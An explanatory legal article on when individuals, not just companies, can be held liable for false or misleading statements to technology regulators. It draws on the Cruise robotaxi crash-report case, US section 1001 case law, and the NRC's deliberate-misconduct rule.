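# Personal liability of executives and engineers for false statements to technology regulators

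## Who answers when a company misinforms a regulator

Personal liability for false statements to regulators lets a government punish individuals, as well as their employer, when a company gives an agency wrong information. It matters most in technical industries, because the agencies that oversee cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence seldom run the systems themselves and learn of many failures from company reports. A company can be fined for a bad report but not imprisoned, so lawmakers in several countries have written rules that also apply to the executives, lawyers and engineers behind the report. Scholars and regulators disagree about whether those rules make reports more truthful or only more cautious.

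### A crash report and its authors

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Federal rules gave Cruise a day to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

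The law firm Quinn Emanuel later traced how that report was written, in an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. Before dawn on October 3, an engineer mentioned the dragging on an internal channel. By that morning, senior leaders had discussed it and more than 100 employees had heard about it. A paralegal, who said he knew nothing about the dragging, drafted the report and sent it to two lawyers and the communications director. The draft then went through small edits, including a change from saying the other car "launched" the woman in front of the Cruise vehicle to saying it "deflected" her. Nobody raised the dragging, and the paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m.

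A second report was due a week later. Cruise left it to the paralegal alone to decide whether anything needed updating. He asked three colleagues for any news of the incident, particularly of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no". The colleague later said he meant only that he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took the reply to mean there was no news of either the pedestrian or the incident, checked the incident database and filed a report containing the sentence "There are no updates related to this incident since the original submission".

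It is hard to say who made that statement. The engineer knew the fact but did not write the report, and the paralegal who wrote it did not, by his account, know the fact. The lawyers saw the first version, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that any of them saw the second. *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2011), describes the Supreme Court's rule for US securities law, under which the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and over whether to communicate it. Someone who merely prepares a statement for another is not its maker. That rule concerns statements to investors, not crash reports. Applied to Cruise, it would identify the maker as either the company or the paralegal, to whom the company had handed the decision, and neither answer is very satisfying.

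The company answered for Cruise's false report about a 2023 crash, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced no charge against any individual. Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the department's November 2024 announcement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge and then hold off while the company meets certain conditions. NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The department gave Cruise credit because the employees it held responsible no longer worked there.

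### Why a company can pay while nobody stands trial

In American criminal law, the doctrine of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer") makes a company guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company policy against the conduct does not necessarily protect the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the guidance that federal prosecutors follow. Prosecutors must prove the employee's own guilt separately, based on what that person knew and intended. Under the guidance, they may not treat a case against the company as a substitute for cases against guilty individuals. A company's settlement may protect its staff from prosecution only in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved leniency policy.

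In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon L. Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped a case against a company. Officers or employees faced charges in only 104 of them, or 34%. Most of the 414 people charged were middle managers. About 15% of the cases against individuals failed, a rate Garrett calls far higher than is typical in white-collar prosecutions. One of his main explanations is that intent is hard to prove inside a complex organization.

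Antitrust is an exception. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025) shows more individuals than companies charged in every year from 2016 to 2025, with 29 individuals and 5 companies charged in 2025. These counts are not directly comparable with Garrett's, since one company may have many guilty employees, but the contrast makes sense. Price-fixing requires people to make a deal with one another, so somebody usually knew about it, whereas a company may file a bad safety report without anyone knowing it is wrong.

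Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, give a simple example of the problem. Employee A certifies to an agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certification. The company has told the government something untrue, although neither employee has lied.

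Courts have sometimes tried to close this gap by combining what different employees know. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a bank that failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. But as Nyquist and colleagues point out, the appeal court still based its finding of intent on one person, a head teller who understood the rule and chose not to file because the man was a good customer. They conclude that courts sometimes combine employees' knowledge but have generally refused to treat combined innocent knowledge as guilty intent. Their firm advises companies, but the cases they cite support this conclusion. When the utility Pacific Gas and Electric stood trial over pipeline safety in 2016, the judge told jurors that they could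 find the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

Adding together what separate employees know can also be unfair to a company. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Connor Elliott imagines a tax preparer who unknowingly submits a false return while the one colleague who knows better is out sick. Under the broadest version of the doctrine, their employer has committed a crime. Elliott argues that courts should instead ask whether the company had built a reporting system capable of gathering and acting on the information the law requires. A company that lets one paralegal decide, without review, whether a crash report needs updating would probably do badly on that test.

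Federal policy has been moving in the opposite direction. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution with a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual, though they allowed for exceptions. If prosecutors apply the policy strictly, Employee A's certification could not lead to a criminal case against the company, because there would be no individual to charge, but civil fines would still be possible.

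Quinn Emanuel, a law firm representing Cruise and General Motors, concluded that the evidence did not establish that any employee meant to mislead regulators about a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgment. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in a settlement to an offense that requires intent. Under the usual legal doctrine, someone at the company must have had that intent, but the public announcement of the settlement does not identify who.

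### What counts as false, and what the speaker has to know

Liability depends on the differences between a few terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Cruise's statement in its second report that there were no updates since the first can illustrate all of them.

A *false* statement is an untrue assertion of fact. Cruise's leaders knew of the dragging before the company filed its first report, so a defense lawyer could argue that nothing had changed and that the sentence Cruise filed on October 10 was literally true. Had Cruise first learned of the dragging on October 5, the sentence would have been false. Even if literally true, it was *misleading*, because a reader would naturally take it to mean that the original account remained complete.

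The difference between a false statement and a misleading one can decide a case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man who had borrowed $219,000 from a failed bank in three loans told the government's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. The Court held unanimously that a statute against "false" statements made to influence the bank-deposit insurer does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One example from the argument was a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. Many other statutes expressly cover misleading statements. Context also matters under statutes that cover only "false" ones. Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked him whether he borrowed $269,000, the sum on his invoice. A reporting form is also a kind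 of question. NHTSA's form required post-crash details, and prosecutors relied on that requirement when they called Cruise's first report inaccurate and incomplete.

A statement is *material* if it is capable of influencing the regulator's decision, whether or not it did. If the update had omitted only the corrected spelling of a street name, "no updates" would have been untrue but immaterial. The dragging plainly bore on whether the cars should stay on the road. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon of October 3, but that does not make the omission immaterial, because the test is whether the statement could have influenced the agency's decision.

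The remaining terms describe the filer's state of mind. In the table's hypothetical, the dragging came to light between the two reports, so "no updates" is untrue. Only the filer's knowledge varies.

| State of mind | Meaning | The filer who writes "no updates" |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Unaware of a serious risk that a careful person would have noticed | Never thinks to ask the engineers |
| Reckless | Aware of a serious risk, and disregards it | Has heard talk of a second movement and files without opening the vehicle's log |
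| Knowing | Aware that the statement is untrue | Has read the engineer's message about the dragging |
| Willful | Aware also that the conduct is unlawful | Has read the message, and knows that filing a false report is a crime |

The first two definitions follow the legal news site SCOTUSblog's summary of the Supreme Court's plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021). The third matches the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, under which a person acts knowingly if they are aware that the relevant circumstances exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* also describes a class of regulatory crimes that may require no guilty state of mind.

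Each higher standard of fault requires better evidence of what a person was thinking, and that evidence usually comes from the company's own messages and drafts. Employees know this, so they have a reason to be careful about what they write, but their care doesn't necessarily make the record more informative.

### Four ways to reach a person

Governments use four main instruments against individuals. A criminal statute, such as the US false-statements law, makes it a crime to lie to the government, with prison as the heaviest penalty. A deliberate-misconduct rule lets an agency act directly against someone who intentionally causes a violation or knowingly submits inaccurate information, without a criminal trial. Under a senior-manager regime, such as the one Britain applies to its banks, each area of the firm has a named executive who is assigned in writing to answer for it. An executive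 certification is a signed statement by a named officer that a report is accurate or that the company complies with a rule; the best-known example covers the financial reports of US public companies.

The criminal statute and the deliberate-misconduct rule depend on finding a culpable person after the event, and there may not be one when knowledge is spread among several people. Senior-manager regimes and certifications name a responsible person beforehand. Cruise's chief legal officer reviewed neither of the first two crash reports before they went to NHTSA. If he had been required to sign them, he would have had a strong reason to ask the engineers what happened after the impact. He would also have had a reason to add qualifications and have other people sign too.

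### Two hypotheses about candor

*Candor* here means telling the regulator promptly and plainly what it needs to know, including unfavorable facts. Handing over the evidence is not enough. Cruise's staff planned to play regulators the full video of the crash and let the "video speak for itself", but at NHTSA the connection failed. The video played perfectly at a meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, but they had to work out for themselves, with as many as half a dozen replays, that the car had moved off with the woman beneath it. Cruise's employees disclosed this fact by showing the video and confirming it when asked, but they were not candid because they did not volunteer it.

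*Defensive documentation* means records and wording produced to protect their author from blame rather than to inform the reader. A typical form is the sub-certification, a signed internal assurance that a subordinate gives the certifying officer to rely on. It can give the officer real information or merely spread the blame to subordinates.

The candor hypothesis is that a person who must answer for a report will find out the truth and tell it. If it is right, then once individuals are liable, companies should report failures sooner after staff learn of them and include more details that can be checked, such as speeds, distances and causes. Regulators should also less often hear the bad news from someone else first, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it did after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

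According to the defensive-documentation hypothesis, the same person will mainly try to avoid blame, producing more paperwork, vaguer wording and more internal sign-offs, but no more information. Reports that grew longer and took more time to arrive, with more hedges and reviewers but no more checkable facts, would support this hypothesis. Both hypotheses could hold at once, for different companies or for different parts of one report.

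Longer reports are not necessarily more honest, and a fall in the number of reported incidents could mean either that products are safer or that companies are reporting less. The reports therefore need to be checked against an outside record, such as video or a later investigation. Extra sign-offs prove little without that check, as Cruise's filings show. Two lawyers and a communications director reviewed the first report, which emerged with a gentler verb and did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The third report, of November 3, went to the chief legal officer, who was under pressure from General Motors and asked for it to be "complete and accurate". A more junior lawyer thought the dragging could wait for a forthcoming recall notice. The report did mention it, but said only that the car was "pulling the individual forward" and gave no distance. By then California had suspended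 Cruise's driverless permit, and NHTSA had had the video for a month.

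## The US false-statements statute and what must be proved against a person

The main American criminal law against lying to the government is section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Statements or entries generally*. It covers statements to federal agencies in interviews, security-clearance forms, mortgage papers and safety reports, even if they are not made under oath. A conviction carries up to five years in prison, or eight if the case involves terrorism or certain sex offenses.

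Congress broadened the statute in 1934, according to the history in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Yermian* (1984). The 1918 version covered only people who intended to defraud the government, which the Court had read to mean cheating it out of money or property. President Roosevelt vetoed a replacement that kept this requirement and lowered the penalties. Congress then passed a version without the requirement, to protect the New Deal agencies from other kinds of deception. A false safety report usually costs the regulator no money, so the 1918 law would seldom have covered one.

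### The elements of the offense

The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out what prosecutors must prove. The defendant must have acted knowingly and willfully, in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government, and must have done at least one of these things:

- concealed a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device"
- made a materially false statement
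- made or used a document knowing that it contained a materially false statement.

A matter is within an agency's jurisdiction if the agency has authority to act in that situation. The defendant need not know that it does. In *Yermian*, a defense contractor asked a new employee, Esmail Yermian, to fill out a worksheet for a security clearance. Yermian left out a conviction for mail fraud and invented two past employers. The company's security officer typed his answers onto a Defense Department form, Yermian signed it, and the officer mailed it to the government. Yermian admitted knowing the answers were false. His only defense was that he had not known they would go to a federal agency, although the form had the department's name on it.

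The Supreme Court ruled against Yermian by five votes to four. The majority read "knowingly and willfully" as applying to the false statement, not to the federal character of the matter. The Court did not decide whether prosecutors must prove any lesser mental state about federal involvement, because the trial judge had told the jury to convict only if Yermian at least should have known where the form was going. A Department of Justice (1990) brief describes a later appeals court decision that they need not. An engineer who gives a colleague a false test result could therefore face liability when the colleague copies it into a federal filing, even if the engineer had never heard of the filing.

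The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), prosecutors accused a property dealer of inflating appraisals and misstating closing costs on federal mortgage forms. The trial judge told the jury that the statements were material and that it need not consider the point. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this violated the defendant's right to have a jury decide every element of the crime, including materiality.

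*Gaudin* breaks materiality into three questions: what statement did the defendant make, what decision was the agency trying to make, and did the statement matter to that decision? In that case, the government called officials from the housing programs to explain why they needed the information. Prosecutors would probably have to present similar testimony in a case about a technical filing, and it would be weak evidence of materiality if the agency collected reports without using them for any identifiable decision.

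### Knowing that it is false, and that it is wrong

A person who repeats a false figure in good faith has not committed the offense. Until 2014, the Justice Department argued that it had to prove only that a defendant acted deliberately and knew the statement was false. It then conceded, in cases under a similar statute about health-care programs, that "willfully" also requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful (Washington Legal Foundation, 2014).

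One of those cases was Kelechi Ajoku's. In *Ajoku v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court set aside the judgment against him and sent the case back because of the government's concession. The appeals court then ordered a new trial in *United States v. Kelechi Ajoku* because the jury had received the wrong definition of willfulness. Mondaq's *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions* quotes a brief in which the department said that the same willfulness standard applies to section 1001.

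According to one appeals court, a defendant must have known that the conduct was "in some general sense, unlawful". The defendant does not need to have known the statute's number or the details of the law. Most adults know that lying on a government form is illegal, and many forms include a warning. The certification above Yermian's signature cited section 1001. He testified that he had not read it, but prosecutors can show a jury a warning like this as evidence of what the defendant knew.

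The 2014 position may restore some of the protection that *Yermian* removed. An engineer who supplies a figure they know is false, believing it is for an internal slide deck, may have no reason to think that doing so is a crime. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the engineer knew a federal agency was involved, but if the engineer didn't know, prosecutors could find it hard to prove willfulness.

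Even a one-word denial can violate the statute. Several lower courts once recognized an exception, the "exculpatory no", for people who merely denied wrongdoing when investigators questioned them. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a union official at home and asked whether he had taken money from a company whose workers the union represented. He said no, and the agents told him they had records proving otherwise. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the statute's text contains no such exception. Justice Department policy is still not to charge a suspect who merely denies guilt under questioning, but prosecutors read it narrowly. It does not cover a longer voluntary account, or a false "no" from someone who approached the government to get a benefit, such as a company applying for a permit.

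Correcting a false statement later is not a defense either. A prompt correction can weaken the proof of materiality, and one appeals court threw out a conviction for that reason in 1982, but the Congressional Research Service found no general safe harbor. This can discourage candor, because an employee who realizes that last month's filing contained a lie must hand the agency evidence of a completed crime to correct it. Someone who made an honest mistake has less to fear, because the original statement was not knowingly false, but they may doubt that a prosecutor will believe them.

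### Literal truth and missing facts

The leading case on evasive answers is *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which concerned perjury. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and Bronston replied that his company had once had an account. That was true, but Bronston had once had a personal account too. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that when a witness gives a true but unresponsive answer, the remedy is for the lawyer to ask a more precise question.

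*Thompson v. United States* (2025), the case of the borrower who mentioned only his first loan, reached a similar result under a statute on false statements to the bank-deposit insurer. Neither decision interprets section 1001. Soon after *Thompson*, the blog Federal Tax Crimes (2025) raised the question of whether prosecutors could still use section 1001 against misleading statements. There is a good argument that they cannot use its false-statement clause, since the U.S. Supreme Court read "false" to mean "not true" and section 1001 uses the same word. Prosecutors can reply that section 1001 also covers "fictitious" and "fraudulent" statements and separately prohibits concealment, while the statute in *Thompson* uses only the word "false."

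Justice Samuel Alito's concurring opinion in *Thompson* explains how a literally true statement can be false in context. In his example, a mother finds an empty plate that had held 12 cookies and asks her daughter whether she ate them all. The daughter, who did, says "I ate three". Her words are literally true, but in answer to that question they mean that she ate only three, which is false. Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and statements that are merely misleading. The full Court sent the case back to the lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought that court had little left to do but uphold the verdict, because the jury had received the correct instruction and had already found Thompson's statements false.

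The wording of the agency's question therefore matters a great deal. A lawyer at a hearing can follow up an evasive answer, but a regulator reading a form may not notice the evasion. A request for "a description of the incident" leaves more room for a true but partial answer than a question about how far the vehicle moved after impact. Prosecutors also cannot base a false-statement charge on a fundamentally ambiguous question, because nobody can knowingly give a false answer to a question with no settled meaning.

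When a report leaves out a fact, the concealment clause may apply, but only if the person had a legal duty to disclose that fact. The best-known decision on this duty is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Safavian* (2008). David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. Before going on a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, he asked the agency for ethics advice and said that Abramoff had no business before it. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *U.S. v. Safavian* (2011), he did not mention that Abramoff had asked him about leasing two GSA properties.

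A jury convicted Safavian of concealment, false statements and obstruction. On concealment, the government argued that by asking for advice he had taken on a duty to disclose everything relevant. The appeals court reversed on all counts. Roll Call's *Appeals Court Tosses Safavian Conviction* (2008) quotes the court's reasoning that the ethics officers could only advise, employees were free to ignore them, and it was "not apparent" how such a voluntary system created a duty enforceable by prosecution. Prosecutors tried Safavian again and won convictions for obstruction and false statements, which the same court upheld in 2011. A person who has no duty to disclose may stay silent, but can still be convicted of making false statements.

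The position is different when a regulator is applying a disclosure law. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, the defendant was a lawyer whose firm had written a report for the government of Ukraine. To decide whether he or the firm had to register, the Justice Department unit that registers foreign agents asked Craig about his statements to the press about the report, and he answered to persuade the unit that they did not. The judge held that the case was unlike *Safavian* and let the concealment charge go ahead, although a jury later acquitted him. In an archived manual section, *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*, the Department of Justice takes the view that section 1001 covers half-truths from a person with a duty to speak the truth.

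The duty to disclose has to be fairly specific. A federal employee's general obligation to report waste and fraud is not enough, and in 2021 another appeals court required fair notice of a duty "to make the particular disclosure". Prosecutors could find such a duty in the crash-report form that Cruise had to fill out. If Cruise had been briefing the agency voluntarily, an individual who left out the dragging would have had a much better defense, although *Less Isn't Always More* (Ammons and Burton, 2019) discusses concealment charges over voluntary disclosures too. A rule that lists the facts a company must report therefore makes omissions easier to prosecute, in addition to helping the agency's analysts.

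### People who did not sign

A company can easily have one person decide what a report says and another person sign it. The person who decided can still be criminally liable, for example under section 2 of Title 18, which makes anyone who aids, induces or willfully causes a federal crime punishable as if they had committed it themselves.

Causing is the most useful of these against executives, because the person who delivers the false statement can be innocent. Suppose the head of a company that makes warehouse robots deletes an injury from a spreadsheet and gives the file to an unsuspecting compliance officer, who copies the total into a federal report. The executive has willfully caused a false statement, even though the compliance officer did not knowingly make one. The narrow definition of a statement's "maker" that the Supreme Court adopted for securities law therefore offers little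 protection here.

Aiding normally involves two guilty people. If an engineer writes a paragraph that both she and her manager know is false, and the manager files it, she can be guilty of aiding him. She must have done something to help and have wanted the false statement to succeed. Knowing that a colleague has filed a false report is not usually enough, though an employee with a personal legal duty to report the facts may be separately liable for staying silent.

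To prove conspiracy, prosecutors must show that two or more people agreed to pursue an unlawful objective, that the defendant joined knowingly and voluntarily, and that at least one conspirator acted to carry out the agreement. Conspiracy is a separate crime with its own five-year maximum sentence. The objective can be to make a false statement in violation of section 1001 or to frustrate a government function by "deceit, craft or trickery", and prosecutors often allege both. A conspirator can also be responsible for foreseeable crimes that other members commit to further the plot. An executive who joined a plan to mislead an agency might therefore be liable for a false statement that someone else made and the executive never saw.

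Courts treat deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge, so an executive who avoids learning that a statement is false can be treated as having known it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the criminal standard, the Supreme Court required a defendant to have believed that a fact was highly probable and to have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to ask an obvious question is negligence, but telling the test team to stop putting failures in writing until the report has been submitted looks much more like deliberate ignorance. Some courts use looser language, requiring only that a defendant "consciously disregarded" the likely falsity of a statement. That is close to recklessness, so the outcome may depend on the court as well as the evidence.

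### Why separate pieces of knowledge do not add up

None of these doctrines lets prosecutors combine what several employees knew and attribute it all to one of them. Suppose the robot company tells a federal agency that it knows of no reportable injuries. A technician knows that a customer's worker broke a wrist but doesn't know about the report. A lawyer knows that a broken bone is reportable but doesn't know about the injury. The manager who signs the report knows neither fact, so none of the three has committed the offense.

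Section 1001 punishes a person who acts "knowingly and willfully", and under *Gaudin* the Constitution requires a jury to find every element proved against the defendant beyond a reasonable doubt. The technician's knowledge is relevant to the manager's guilt only if it helps to show what the manager knew, for example because the technician emailed him about the wrist. *Respondeat superior* imposes liability only on the employer. It does not attribute the company's knowledge to its staff, or one colleague's knowledge to another, so a chief executive is not guilty merely because subordinates knew the truth.

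A conspiracy charge also fails if nobody knew the statement was false, because they cannot have agreed to make a false one. Someone who arranged for different people to hold different facts may be liable under the doctrine of deliberate ignorance, but in most companies knowledge is divided without anybody planning it. Engineers work on components, lawyers read regulations, and a third group fills in the forms.

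As a result, prosecutors look for a point at which one person learned all the relevant facts, such as a meeting, a copied email or a comment on a draft. The statute gives the manager who signs a strong incentive not to lie, but a much weaker incentive to check with the technician.

### Statements to Congress and to the states

Section 1001 applies widely within the executive branch but more narrowly in the courts and Congress. It does not cover what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in a court case. In Congress, section 1001(c) limits it to administrative matters and to investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. Administrative matters include procurement, personnel and any document that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress. An executive who lies to a committee's investigators can be guilty without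 having taken an oath. The statute probably would not cover the same lie in a reply to a single senator's letter that was unconnected to a committee inquiry, or most of what executives tell lawmakers when lobbying on a bill.

A larger gap is that a filing made only to a state agency, under a state law, is not ordinarily within federal jurisdiction. There are exceptions where federal money or regulation is involved. The Congressional Research Service cites cases about false payroll reports to a state transportation agency on a federally funded highway project, and about false statements to a state deputy fire marshal during a joint investigation with federal agents. But one appeals court held that the statute did not cover lying to a private company about its federal contract. Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA were plainly federal matters, but a false statement made only to California's Department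 of Motor Vehicles would more likely have been a matter for state law.

State criminal codes vary. California's perjury law covers testimony and written statements certified under penalty of perjury. New York makes it a crime to present a document to a public office for filing knowing it contains false information, and the crime becomes a felony if the person intends to defraud the state. A state legislature that requires companies to send reports to a state office cannot count on section 1001 to deter the people who write them from lying. It can require a signature under penalty of perjury, rely on a general filing offense, or write a new prohibition into the reporting law. Otherwise, a person who lies in an unsworn report may face little criminal risk, depending on the state.

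### Other charges prosecutors can bring

Prosecutors still use section 1001 regularly. TRAC, a research group that compiles data on federal prosecutions, lists 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions under it in fiscal year 2026 up to March in *Statements or entries generally*. A false report to a regulator may also fit several other offenses, which can be easier to prove or carry longer sentences.

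| Offense | Main requirements | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statement (section 1001) | A material falsehood or concealment in a federal matter, knowingly and willfully | 5 years in most cases |
| Perjury (section 1621) | A material statement that the person does not believe, under oath or penalty of perjury | 5 years |
| Falsifying records (section 1519) | A knowingly falsified or concealed record, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years |
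| Wire fraud (section 1343) | A scheme to obtain money or property by material deception, using interstate communications | 20 years in most cases |

Perjury is generally harder to prove than a false statement because it requires an oath or its equivalent, and an old rule of evidence, still in force for section 1621, traditionally requires two witnesses or one witness with corroboration. It is also almost entirely a crime of individuals. Courts have convicted companies under section 1001, but rarely if ever for perjured testimony. The sentencing guidelines treat perjury as more serious. Before adjustments for loss and other circumstances, they place it at level 14 on a 43-level scale, compared with level 6 for an ordinary false statement.

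*Obstruction of Justice* (Doyle, 2007) describes obstruction as several crimes. The one most relevant to company reports is section 1519, which Congress passed as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the Enron accounting scandal. *SCOTUS Confines §1519 Venue for Document Falsification Charges to Location of Alleged* (Barnes & Thornburg) quotes the section, which covers anyone who "knowingly alters, destroys, mutilates, conceals, covers up, falsifies" a record with the required intent. The offense Cruise admitted closely follows this language. Section 1519 does not use the word "willfully" or mention materiality, so prosecutors can avoid two arguments a defendant would raise under section 1001, but they must prove what the person was trying to achieve.

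Prosecutors must also bring the case in the right place. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) reports a unanimous ruling that prosecutors should have brought the charge of falsifying an invoice against a former Twitter employee in Seattle, where he made the invoice, not in California, where the investigators were. Epstein Becker Green's *SCOTUS Venue in White-Collar Case Tied to Proscribed Conduct Not Intended Effects* compares the ruling with the 2023 case of former congressman Jeff Fortenberry, whose section 1001 convictions an appeals court reversed for a similar reason. If a company's engineers, lawyers and executives work in different states, prosecutors could have several possible locations to choose from, or could find it hard to try everyone together.

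Wire fraud is the best-known charge, but it is often a poor fit for lies to a regulator. The scheme must aim to obtain money or property, and in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued gambling licenses were not its property. A person who lies to obtain a license or avoid a recall has interfered with regulation rather than taken the agency's property. Prosecutors therefore tend to look for someone else who lost money, such as a customer who bought the product or an investor in the company. Steptoe's *US Supreme Court Further Constricts Fraud Prosecutions With Thompson Decision* places *Thompson* among several decisions that have narrowed white-collar charges. But two months after *Thompson*, in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Court upheld the fraud convictions of contractors who had lied to win public work, even though the government could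 not show that they had meant to cause it a net financial loss.

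## Rules that reach individuals without a criminal trial

A regulator that catches an engineer lying may care more about keeping him out of future safety-critical work than about sending him to prison. If a rule binds him directly, the agency can act against him without having to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants and many users of radioactive material, has such a rule. Britain's financial regulators decide in advance which executive is responsible for each part of a firm, and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 adapted that idea for technology companies.

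### The nuclear deliberate-misconduct rule

The NRC mostly licenses organizations. Before 1991, if a plant worker without a personal license falsified a record, the agency acted against the plant, for example by fining it or ordering it to remove the worker. In its 1990 proposal for a new rule, attached to an email between NRC officials (Evans, 2002, *Background Information*), the agency explained why this was not enough. A worker who lost a job for misconduct could find another at a different licensed facility, often without the new employer knowing about the misconduct. Former employers were reluctant to pass on damaging information because they feared lawsuits. Contractors and suppliers had also willfully caused violations, and many held no license that the NRC could revoke.

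The Commission adopted the deliberate-misconduct rule in August 1991. The version for reactors is section 50.5 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and parallel sections cover other nuclear activities. According to eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct*, the government's online text of the regulation, the rule applies to license holders, license applicants and their employees. It also applies to contractors, suppliers, consultants and their employees if they knowingly provide goods or services related to the licensed work, so it can cover a technician at a valve manufacturer as well as a plant's vice president.

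The rule prohibits two things:

- deliberate misconduct that causes a licensee or applicant to violate an NRC requirement, or would have done so if nobody had detected it
- deliberately submitting information that the person knows is incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC.

The second prohibition is wider than section 1001, the criminal false-statements statute, in two ways. First, it covers information that a person knows is "incomplete", so the agency can act against a half-truth without the arguments about literal truth that decided *Thompson*. Second, the information does not have to go to the government, so if the valve technician knowingly sends a plant a false test certificate, he can violate the rule even if the plant never forwards it to the NRC.

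Under the first prohibition, a person must know either that the act would put the company in violation or that it breaks a procedure, contract or policy of the company or its contractor. Employees usually know workplace procedures better than federal regulations. The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* describes a former reactor operator at Arkansas Nuclear One who visited non-work websites hundreds of times while on watch. The agency found deliberate misconduct because he had knowingly disregarded a plant procedure.

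The 1990 draft also covered "careless disregard", which included indifference to whether one was breaking a requirement. The agency soon dropped this and limited the rule to people who knowingly violate a requirement. The Commission said in 1991 that conscientious people should have "no fear of individual liability" for honest mistakes.

On deliberate ignorance, the NRC's civil rule is narrower than the criminal law, which treats it as knowledge. In the Davis-Besse reactor case, a criminal jury and an NRC hearing board reached opposite conclusions about the same engineer. The agency later proposed adding deliberate ignorance to the rule but dropped the proposal in *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

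The NRC's original rule did not cover license applicants. In 1993, the agency found that it had granted a license on the basis of false information from an applicant's consultant. It revoked the license but, according to an NRC announcement, had no authority to act against the individuals. *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* (NRC, 1998) closed this gap by extending the rule to applicants, their employees and their consultants.

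The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected that the NRC lacked power over people without licenses and that section 1001 was already an adequate deterrent. The NRC replied that Congress had given it authority over nuclear activities broad enough to cover the people who take part in them. It added that section 1001 covers false statements but not the other misconduct in the rule, and that civil sanctions are more likely to be used because they are less drastic. This last argument is the main practical case for a civil rule, and it can be partly tested against enforcement records.

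A utility worried instead that if it later corrected the preliminary data its staff sometimes sent the agency before meetings, the first version would look like misconduct. The NRC answered that submitting information acknowledged to be incomplete is not deliberate misconduct if the sender acts in good faith, uses the best information available and corrects it later. This protects early disclosure, but it also gives cautious engineers a reason to mark everything "preliminary", which would make the label uninformative.

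### What the NRC can do to a person

The NRC's 1990 proposal set the standard of proof for orders against individuals at a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the wrongdoing more likely than not occurred. The mildest formal sanction is a notice of violation, a finding that the person broke a rule. The most serious is usually an order that bars someone from NRC-licensed work. An order can also require the person to complete training, notify the agency before returning to the field or tell prospective employers about the order. These disclosure requirements address the problem of workers moving quietly between plants.

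Under the NRC's Enforcement Policy as it stood before a February 2026 revision, bans normally last no more than five years, though permanent bans are possible. Staff set the starting length by the significance of the violation and the person's level of responsibility, so a senior manager in a serious case starts at five years. The agency normally publishes its actions against individuals online. It typically takes no action against an employee whose conduct resulted from poor training or inadequate procedures.

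The NRC rarely fines individuals. One exception is for directors and responsible officers, who have a personal duty under a separate law to notify the agency when they learn of certain safety defects. That law penalizes them for staying silent, whereas section 50.5 applies to silence only when it amounts to deliberate misconduct or when the person knowingly leaves a submission incomplete.

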